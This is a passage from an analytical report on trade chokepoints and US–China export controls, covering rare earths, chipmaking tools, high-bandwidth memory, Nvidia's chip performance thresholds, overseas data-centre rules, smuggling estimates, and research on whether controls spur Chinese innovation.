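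The theory fits some supply chains better than others. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell. Rare earths are also mined outside China, but those mines have often sent their ore to Chinese refineries, so refining works much like a hub.

### Which steps pass the tests

| Step | Who supplies it | Closest substitute | Time to replace | Who can stop sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
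| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Older machines, slower and more wasteful | Probably a decade or more | The Netherlands and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix about 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% (late 2025) | Ordinary memory, far slower | Several years | South Korea and the United States |
| Rare earths | China, about 60% of mining and 90% of processing | Few, and often worse | A decade or more for some elements | China |
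| Drug ingredients | China, about 8% of US supply by volume, but some chemicals come only from China | Varies by drug | Months to years | China, and India for many finished ingredients |
| Contract manufacturing of biological drugs | Lonza, Samsung Biologics, WuXi Biologics (about a tenth of the market) and others | Another contractor | Up to eight years, by customers' estimates | China, for plants on its territory |

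ASML's machines are the clearest case of a chokepoint. The company began work on extreme ultraviolet light in the late 1990s, and its customers only started mass-producing chips with it around 2019. Chinese engineers have built a prototype, but it is far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory. ASML buys essential parts from American suppliers, including its own subsidiary in San Diego, so the American and Dutch governments both have a say in its sales.

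High-bandwidth memory is also a chokepoint, although the Chinese company CXMT is trying to make its own. The three leading suppliers have had more orders than they can fill, so a customer that loses one can't count on the other two to replace it.

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate because they are chemically similar. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep working at high temperatures, which matters in an electric car or a missile. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) puts China's share at roughly 60 percent of mining and 90 percent of processing. A manufacturer could switch to ordinary ferrite magnets, but an electric car's motor would be about 30 percent heavier. The quantities are tiny, so carmakers would happily pay several times the usual price, but paying more doesn't help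 if the exporter has no licence.

Drug ingredients are harder to judge because the dependence is hidden. US Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines, estimated that China supplied only about 8 percent of the active ingredients in American prescription drugs in 2024, by volume, far less than India. But Indian factories buy many of their starting chemicals from China, and US Pharmacopeia counted nearly 700 American medicines that use at least one chemical made only in China. China could therefore cause shortages of particular drugs, including antibiotics, despite its small share. Cutting off supplies would also hurt patients in India, Europe and Africa. American hospitals could prepare by storing pills, many of which keep for years.

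Contract manufacturing is a weaker chokepoint than survey figures suggest. A 2024 survey of 124 companies by the trade group BIO put American companies' dependence on Chinese manufacturers at 79 percent, but it counted any company with at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer. The companies thought switching could take up to eight years, and a company whose only plant is in China could be in serious trouble. But Switzerland, South Korea and the United States all have large contractors, so a cut-off would affect individual drugs and companies more than the whole US drug supply.

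### China's rare-earth controls and the trade truce

China's rare-earth controls are the best evidence that the United States is vulnerable too. In April 2025, days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for every export of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Licences came slowly, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would speed up licences, and the United States lifted its new restrictions on selling chip-design software and ethane to China.

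Foreign companies also complained that Chinese officials asked for details of their products and customers before granting licences. Officials who license magnet sales therefore learn who needs the magnets, which is an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

The larger confrontation began on 29 September 2025, when the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms already on its lists. Ten days later China announced new controls, as the Chinese trade scholar Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. China added five more rare earths, battery technology and industrial diamonds, and claimed authority over products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value.

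China had copied this last idea from the American foreign direct product rule. It already had the legal basis in its own export regulations. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* points out that, unlike the American rule, the Chinese version lets the commerce ministry decide when to apply it. That gives officials more room to bargain and makes it harder for foreign companies to know what to expect.

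Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. After he and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule and cut tariffs. On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause to 10 January 2027 without giving other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences for the original seven elements were never part of the pause and remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

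It is hard to tell how much China gained from its rare-earth controls, because Trump also wanted a deal for other reasons, including soybean sales. The timing suggests that the controls led to the suspension of the ownership rule. They did not end American chip controls, which Washington tightened again a week after the November 2026 extension. China did not respond by cutting off minerals. It was reported on 24 November to have extended a separate suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers to 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

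IFP, a Washington think tank, warned that trading export controls for minerals would encourage China to escalate again and ask for more. That worry is reasonable, but Beijing has equal reason to worry about what Washington will demand once it learns that it can trade new restrictions for concessions.

China has used the same power more selectively during the truce, by banning exports to named organisations. This puts pressure on a government without stopping car factories worldwide. In February 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control order including 20 Japanese entities* (2026). In June it did the same to ten American companies, some of them in rare earths and drones, two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list of Chinese military companies,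 according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026).

### The October 2026 draft on AI

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export controls: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires permission to export a longer list of others. China added battery technologies in July 2025, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) described as a sign that Beijing was confident of leading the world in them.

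*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that 14 of the technologies would go on China's prohibited list and 26 on its restricted list. The government would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Companies would need permission to export methods for designing stacked AI chips.

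The exceptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Anything already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the other measures until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account tied to the state broadcaster.

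The commerce ministry says the draft is routine, targets no country and is partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. Cui told Global Times that the draft would stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's best technology while restricting their own. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as a reminder that Beijing could stop the flow of open models (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, The Straits Times, 2026).

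Chinese AI models would make a poor chokepoint today, though. A start-up in Jakarta that relies on DeepSeek can keep running the copy it has downloaded, or switch to an American model if it is willing to pay more. China could withhold the next model, so its leverage would grow if foreign companies came to depend on regular updates and had no affordable alternative. The solar items are a more serious threat, because a country that wants its own panel factories may need Chinese equipment and know-how to build them.

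### Whether using a chokepoint destroys it

Customers who lose a supply look for ways to do without it. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. If this always happened quickly, a government could use a chokepoint only once.

Alfaro and colleagues tested this on China's first rare-earth cut-off. In July 2010 the Chinese government cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. In September, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats, shipments to Japan stopped. Prices rose 10-fold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium. The United States, Japan and the European Union won a case at the World Trade Organization, and China dropped the quotas in 2015.

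The economists first measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was:

sensitivity = sum over elements of (amount the industry needs × difficulty of substitution).

The difficulty score runs from 0, for an element with perfect substitutes, to 100, for one with none. Suppose two industries each need a tenth of a cent's worth of rare earths for every dollar of output. If one uses an element that scores 90 and the other an element that scores 40, their sensitivities are 0.09 and 0.04.

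They then compared how more and less sensitive industries changed after 2010, using data from 2002 to 2018 for the 50 largest economies. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of anything that influenced all industries in a country equally. They used a language model to pick out patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them.

Outside China, industries one standard deviation more sensitive than average received 7.4 percent more of these patents after the cut. Their exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about 2.8 percent over eight years. The economists found no clear increase in either patents or export growth in China's own sensitive industries. In their model of world trade, the cut would have done considerable harm to other countries if technology had not changed, but innovation offset nearly all of it.

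The quotas are a convincing cause of the surge in magnet patents, although the growth of electric cars and wind turbines in the same years could also have led to new ones. The economists control for each industry's total patenting, and the surge faded after 2015, when China lifted the quotas but that growth continued. The export result is close to zero for the United States and stronger for Japan. It also comes from comparing industries with each other, so it can't show by itself that any industry was better off than it would have been without the quotas.

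Still, China kept its chokepoint in rare earths, and Ford ran out of magnets fifteen years after the first cut-off. China mined 98 percent of the world's rare earths in 2009 and mines about 60 percent now, but it still does about 90 percent of the processing. The Australian company Lynas got approval for a refinery in Malaysia in 2007 and began producing there in 2013, but it produced mostly the lighter and more plentiful elements. The company that reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California went bankrupt in 2015, and its successor restarted the mine in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder.

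Both findings can be true because using less of a material is quicker than building a new industry to produce it. Once the quotas ended and prices fell, new mines struggled to make money and companies had less reason to look for substitutes. A government can therefore preserve a chokepoint by using it briefly and then selling cheaply again. This is harder if its customers' governments keep paying for alternatives after the crisis. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed the owner of Mountain Pass a ten-year minimum price well above the market price at the time. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028.

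## How export controls on AI chips work and what they have achieved

The United States has a chokepoint of its own in AI chips. Nvidia designs the best ones, and no factory can make them without American tools and software. Since October 2022 the American government has used this position to keep the most powerful chips out of China. The rules set performance limits, and Nvidia has designed several products to fall just below them.

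### How the rule measures a chip

The current thresholds come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same at both lengths. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the controls use the highest value.

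In 2023 the bureau added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip in square millimetres.

CSET suggests that officials were worried about Chinese companies buying weaker chips in larger numbers. Simply lowering the limit on total processing performance (TPP) would also have covered gaming chips and discontinued products, which officials did not want to control.

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Since November 2023, a data-centre chip has needed one if it meets any of these conditions:

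- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

For some of the weaker chips, the exporter can notify the bureau in advance instead of applying for a full licence.

Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 826 square millimetres. Its scores are

312 × 16 = 4,992 and 4,992 / 826 ≈ 6.0.

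The same arithmetic for three later chips shows why Nvidia kept redesigning its products.

| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
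| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Nvidia made the H800, an H100 with slower links, for China after the 2022 rule. The 2023 rule stopped its sale by dropping the test of link speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400, and a density a little under 3.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled, which lowers its density as well as its TPP.

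Neither measure counts memory. To produce each word, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how quickly the model can answer. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it could read a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, about 48 times a second. The H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and could do so about 57 times. That 19 percent difference is close to the 20 percent advantage in running models that the Institute for Progress (IFP) reports for the H20 in *The H20 Problem*. When a company trains a model or answers many users at once, arithmetic speed matters more, and the H100 is far ahead. The H20 was therefore a poor chip for training but a good one for serving customers, and the rule allowed it because officials had been thinking mainly about training.

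### From the first rule to the H200

A month after the 2022 rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links between chips. Officials had expected a new design for the Chinese market to take years, leaving Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, according to congressional testimony by Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS.

The 2023 rule also required licences for chip exports to several dozen other countries that the bureau thought might pass chips on, and to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data centre was. The bureau would normally refuse applications for China and approve those for most of the other countries.

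In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers were buying from South Korea. The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of the memory package. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that it doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could still buy an Nvidia H20 with its memory attached, but Huawei could not buy the same memory for its own chips.

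Biden's last major chip rule, the AI diffusion framework of January 2025, sorted the world's countries into three tiers, with close allies almost unrestricted and arms-embargoed countries almost cut off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that the rule also put the weights (parameters) of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. It limited most middle-tier countries to 790 million TPP each through 2027, which is about 50,000 H100s, or five of the ten-thousand-chip clusters in the earlier training example. American chip companies and several partner governments objected, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

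The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 would now require a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip. They also discouraged large companies from buying it, and Nvidia sold very few.

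In December 2025 Trump went much further and allowed sales of the H200, an H100 with faster and larger memory, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau used to presume refusal but now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the customer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. China's total purchases of a chip may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

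Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much the policy narrows the gap in chip quality. Nvidia's B300, the best chip in their data, has 23.6 times the total processing performance of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Per dollar spent, the gap falls from about 5.2 times to 2.6 times. The policy therefore returned the gap to where the 2022 rule would have left it.

The volume limit is also high. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. The AI chips Huawei produced in 2025 probably had less than a third of that combined TPP, based on the estimates below. However, the bureau can refuse any application, and the Chinese government can tell its companies not to buy.

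Under the new policy, a Chinese company might get a licence for H200s in Beijing while the bureau presumed refusal for the same company's data centre in Singapore. Some exporters thought that the end of the diffusion rule had removed the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 the bureau told them that the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains.

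### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could still legally rent chips they could not buy, because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count providing computing power over a network as an export. The bureau gave this advice in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The rule of 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later, closes much of this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that the operator will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that data centres networked to work as one count together.

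The threshold is equal to

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

One H100 would need about 2,850 years for the training run calculated earlier, so 758 of them would need nearly four years. The limit is high enough for a university group or a small start-up but too low for a company training a frontier model.

Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. US-headquartered companies are exempt in those countries if the exporter files regular reports. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan,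 2026).

Online shops and social media companies can keep using rented chips for their recommendation systems. That exemption will be hard to police, because the same chips can also train language models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the controls, which assume that someone can check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale but provide no way to do it. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on remote access, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

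The rule's stated purpose is to keep companies in countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The rule's success depends on licensing decisions the bureau has not yet made. If Trump wants something from Xi, he could easily offer generous licences in return.

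### Whether compute holds Chinese developers back

Supporters of the export controls argue that better models need more compute, that China can't soon make enough chips of its own, that few restricted chips reach China, and that the resulting delay is worth more to the United States than the lost sales.

Chinese developers largely agree with the claim about compute. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than its American competitors because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote far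 more to research. He estimated the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

In August 2025, by contrast, Tencent executives told investors that they had enough chips for training. But Tencent had a large stock of Nvidia chips and wasn't trying as hard as DeepSeek to reach the frontier. Executives also have reasons to reassure investors, and engineers have reasons to blame the hardware when a competitor's model is better.

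How much delay a shortage causes is a separate matter. Suppose that the leader has g times as much compute as the follower. Suppose also that better methods and bigger clusters together multiply the effective compute of both by r each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present position after

delay in years = ln(g) / ln(r).

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing about fourfold a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these make r about 12. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be

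ln(10) / ln(12) ≈ 0.93 years,

or 11 months, behind. If the follower's clusters could not grow at all, it would have only the better methods to rely on, and the delay would be ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. It would also lengthen every year as the leader kept building.

Export controls therefore have a much larger effect if they stop Chinese compute from growing than if they only keep it smaller. So far they have only kept it smaller. In this simple model, the average lag of seven months that Epoch measured would correspond to a fourfold difference in compute, but the model leaves out that Chinese developers also catch up partly by learning from American models and papers.

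The lag has not clearly grown since 2022. Critics who conclude that the controls failed may be right, but this is weak evidence because Chinese companies could still get useful chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough, on about 2,000 H800s, which the first rule allowed Nvidia to sell. Chinese companies then bought H20s and rented H100s abroad. Nobody knows how large the lag would be if the government had closed these routes in 2022, or if it had never imposed controls.

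### How many chips China can make

Huawei makes the best Chinese AI chips. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives its 910C a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,032, about three-quarters of the H100's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C's real performance to be lower, at about 60 percent of the H100's.

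Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of the 910C chips and does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but uses nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity for this, but it is less clear whether Huawei can get enough chips.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow as that percentage falls. If Nvidia's output grew fivefold over those two years, Huawei could double its own and be at about 2 percent of Nvidia's.

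Huawei planned to grow faster than that. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it aimed to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, which would have the combined TPP of roughly 456,000 H100s. Two shortages make that target hard to reach.

SMIC, which makes the processors, has to use the older lithography machines and spoils many chips. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20 percent a year before. CSET describes China's capacity for chips of this generation as "highly limited", and Huawei also needs some of that capacity for its phones. Part of Huawei's supply came from outside China. Allen reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies. The bureau has since told factories to presume that an advanced design needs a licence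 unless someone the bureau trusts vouches that it doesn't, and the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways around that presumption.

Memory may be the tighter limit. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) named it as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Each 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 600,000 chips need 4.8 million stacks. Huawei bought a large stock before the December 2024 controls, but once that runs out it depends on Chinese suppliers that are only starting to make HBM. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that those suppliers planned to ship HBM3, the type in the H100, by 2026.

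These are outside estimates of figures that Huawei keeps secret, and most date from 2025. American officials have an interest in low estimates, which suggest that the controls are working. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for Huawei to match Nvidia's output.

Measures of the compute that China already has show a smaller gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) catalogued 500 large AI computing clusters and found that China had about 15 percent of their combined performance in March 2025, against 75 percent for the United States. The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their clusters. Much of China's 15 percent came from Nvidia chips, so the figure reflects past sales more than what China can build.

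Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, but manufacturers in America and continental Europe acquired it anyway. The comparison is useful but limited, because a skilled mechanic could emigrate and build a spinning machine from memory, while nobody can do that with a lithography machine that took ASML two decades to develop. China could plausibly make enough of its own chips in the 2030s, but the evidence suggests that it can't do so in the next two or three years.

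### How many restricted chips get through

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

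Whether 140,000 is a small number depends on the comparison. The four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million chips of the H100's generation in 2024, by Nvidia's count, so the smuggled chips came to about a tenth of what those four companies had bought. They look much more important next to China's own production. If all of them were H100s, their combined TPP was

140,000 × 15,824 ≈ 2.2 billion,

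while 200,000 of Huawei's 910C would have

200,000 × 12,032 ≈ 2.4 billion.

Smuggling in 2024 may have given China nearly as much compute as Huawei's factories did in 2025. At the bottom of the estimated range, 10,000 chips, the amount would have been trivial. With an estimate this uncertain, no one can confidently claim that leakage is small.

Overseas rental may be even larger. The bureau waited 18 months to replace the diffusion rule, and in that time "billions of dollars' worth" of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. At roughly $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 chips.

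American and Singaporean authorities have been investigating whether some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. The company says it complies with all export rules. Even if every chip stayed in South-East Asia, Chinese customers could rent them, and most lawyers thought this was legal before November 2026. The new rule's text treats some of those earlier arrangements more strictly, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

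From the American point of view, rental is less harmful than smuggling because it can be stopped. If the bureau enforces the new rule, Chinese companies will lose access to the chips they rent, whereas a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen will keep working for years. This was an argument for allowing rental in peacetime while keeping the option to cut it off, an option the administration has now used.

### Whether selling would serve the United States better

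Nvidia argued against the export controls most forcefully in 2025, when Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent under Biden. Nvidia had earned $17 billion in China in the year to January 2025, about 13 percent of its revenue. Huang argued that the lost money would have paid for American research and that the controls had protected Huawei from competition in its home market.

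The most important part of the argument concerns software. Programmers who write AI software for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA tools, and they have to rewrite and retest their work if they move to another company's chips. A large share of the world's AI programmers are Chinese. If they have to use Huawei's chips, they will fix the problems in Huawei's software, and Huawei could later sell a much better product in Indonesia or Brazil. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made this argument in July 2025, when he said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack".

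The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which receives funding from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that a complete break with China would cost American semiconductor companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut their research spending by about $14 billion. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including those in cars and washing machines, which the US government still mostly allows companies to sell to China. The estimate is a good reason not to cut off all chip sales, but it is a poor guide to the cost of restricting AI chips alone.

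For AI chips, the loss has been smaller than Nvidia feared. Its revenue grew by about two-thirds in the year to January 2026, although it sold almost no AI chips to China in the second half of that year. Customers elsewhere wanted every chip it could make. When supply is that short, a chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other customers, so stopping the sale costs Nvidia little and gives an American or European customer more compute. The loss would become more serious if demand elsewhere fell and left Nvidia with large numbers of chips it couldn't sell.

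The hope of keeping China dependent on foreign chips conflicts with the Chinese government's policy. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, writes in *Chip War* (2022) that Made in China 2025 aimed to cut the imported share of China's chips from 85 percent in 2015 to 30 percent by 2025, a target that predates the controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Lutnick's remark. It is unlikely to let Chinese companies become dependent on foreign chips, and China will probably buy them only for as long as it needs them.

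Miller's history doesn't fully rebut Nvidia's argument. Before 2022, Chinese companies mostly ignored the government's target and bought the better chip. The controls gave Alibaba and Tencent a commercial reason to work with Huawei. Even so, Huawei can't supply its home market, let alone Indonesia's, so the danger of it becoming a worldwide standard is some years off. If Huawei began to export in volume, the United States could allow more sales and would still have benefited from the delay.

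Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, object mainly on military grounds, arguing that chips sold to a Chinese company may end up helping the Chinese armed forces. Huang replied that no army would rely on a supplier that its adversary could cut off. But Reuters had found public tenders in which Chinese military institutes and universities bought restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 ban. The quantities were small, so the purchases are better evidence that these buyers were willing to use Nvidia chips than that the chips had any real effect on China's military strength.

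The Council on Foreign Relations makes the simplest case against selling the H200, which is that the chip trains models far better than anything else available in China. This argument is more persuasive than the military one because it doesn't depend on guessing who will use the chips. If Chinese companies are short of compute, as their own engineers say, several hundred thousand H200s would directly relieve the shortage. The argument is weaker for a chip like the H20, which Chinese companies can replace with a Huawei chip for many purposes.

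Nvidia's supporters have a fair complaint about how Washington has handled export controls. Each time the government approved a chip and then banned it, Chinese companies had time to stock up and learned not to rely on American suppliers. A steady policy of selling older chips would at least have earned money and kept some customers, while a strict policy from 2022 would have delayed China longer. By switching between them, the United States has lost some of the sales and customers as well as some of the delay.

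## Whether export controls slow or spur innovation in Chinese firms

Critics of export controls argue that a company cut off from a foreign product will learn to make its own. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning invention prompted by scarcity or high prices. John Hicks proposed the idea in 1932 to explain why employers facing high wages look for labour-saving machines. A more recent example is the jump in patents for using fewer rare earths after China's 2010 quota cut.

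It is easy to confuse whether the targeted companies invent more, whether they invent better things, and whether they close the gap with foreign technology. A company might file many patents of little value, or make real improvements and still fall further behind a competitor that improves faster.

Controls can even speed up a company's research and set it back for years at the same time. Suppose that losing American parts immediately makes a company's products 30 percent worse, and that the company then improves them by 15 percent a year instead of 10. It gets back to where it would have been after

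ln(1/0.7) / ln(1.15/1.10) ≈ 8 years.

The numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen in reality, so higher research spending alone doesn't mean a control has failed.

### How researchers estimate the effect

Chinese companies were spending more on research almost every year anyway, so a rise after a new control proves little. Most of the studies below use difference-in-differences, the method from the rare-earth study, to compare the change at companies that the control affected with the change at similar companies that it did not. If affected companies went from 10 patents a year to 16 while the others went from 8 to 11, the estimated effect is

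(16 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 3 patents a year.

This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the control. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the control, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The assumption is especially doubtful here because American officials don't choose their targets at random.

### The 2007 rule

The best evidence that export controls spur innovation in Chinese firms comes from an older American rule. In June 2007 the Commerce Department began to require a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft rule covered 77 product groups. After a review, officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59, which included a lot of electrical equipment and machinery.

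*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with those that had imported only goods from the 18 spared groups. Relative to the comparison group, affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of what they had lost. The rule also hurt buyers with no military ties, because many American exporters avoided any sale that might get them into trouble.

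The affected companies invented more. Relative to the comparison group, their research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Patent applications in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent, but applications on other subjects also rose, by 41.6 percent, so these companies were doing more than copying the missing parts. But their sales were 3.4 percent lower and their capital 5.7 percent lower.

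Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, related patent applications rose by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier a year, so 100 suppliers would have gone from about two applications a year to about nine. The tax invoices that link suppliers to customers begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some companies may have become suppliers by then because they had already invented a substitute, which would exaggerate the effect.

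The results for the importers are more convincing. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. The number of patents that examiners later granted also rose, which suggests that companies were not just filing worthless applications.

The study's weak point is that officials chose the exceptions by considering each product's military usefulness first, then how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. If Beijing was already putting more money into militarily useful technology, the affected companies would have filed more patents even without an American rule. The study also leaves open whether the extra research made anyone more productive.

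### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List restricts almost everything American that a named company might buy. Before 2018, the Commerce Department never added more than 25 Chinese companies in a year, but it has added an average of about 140 a year since.

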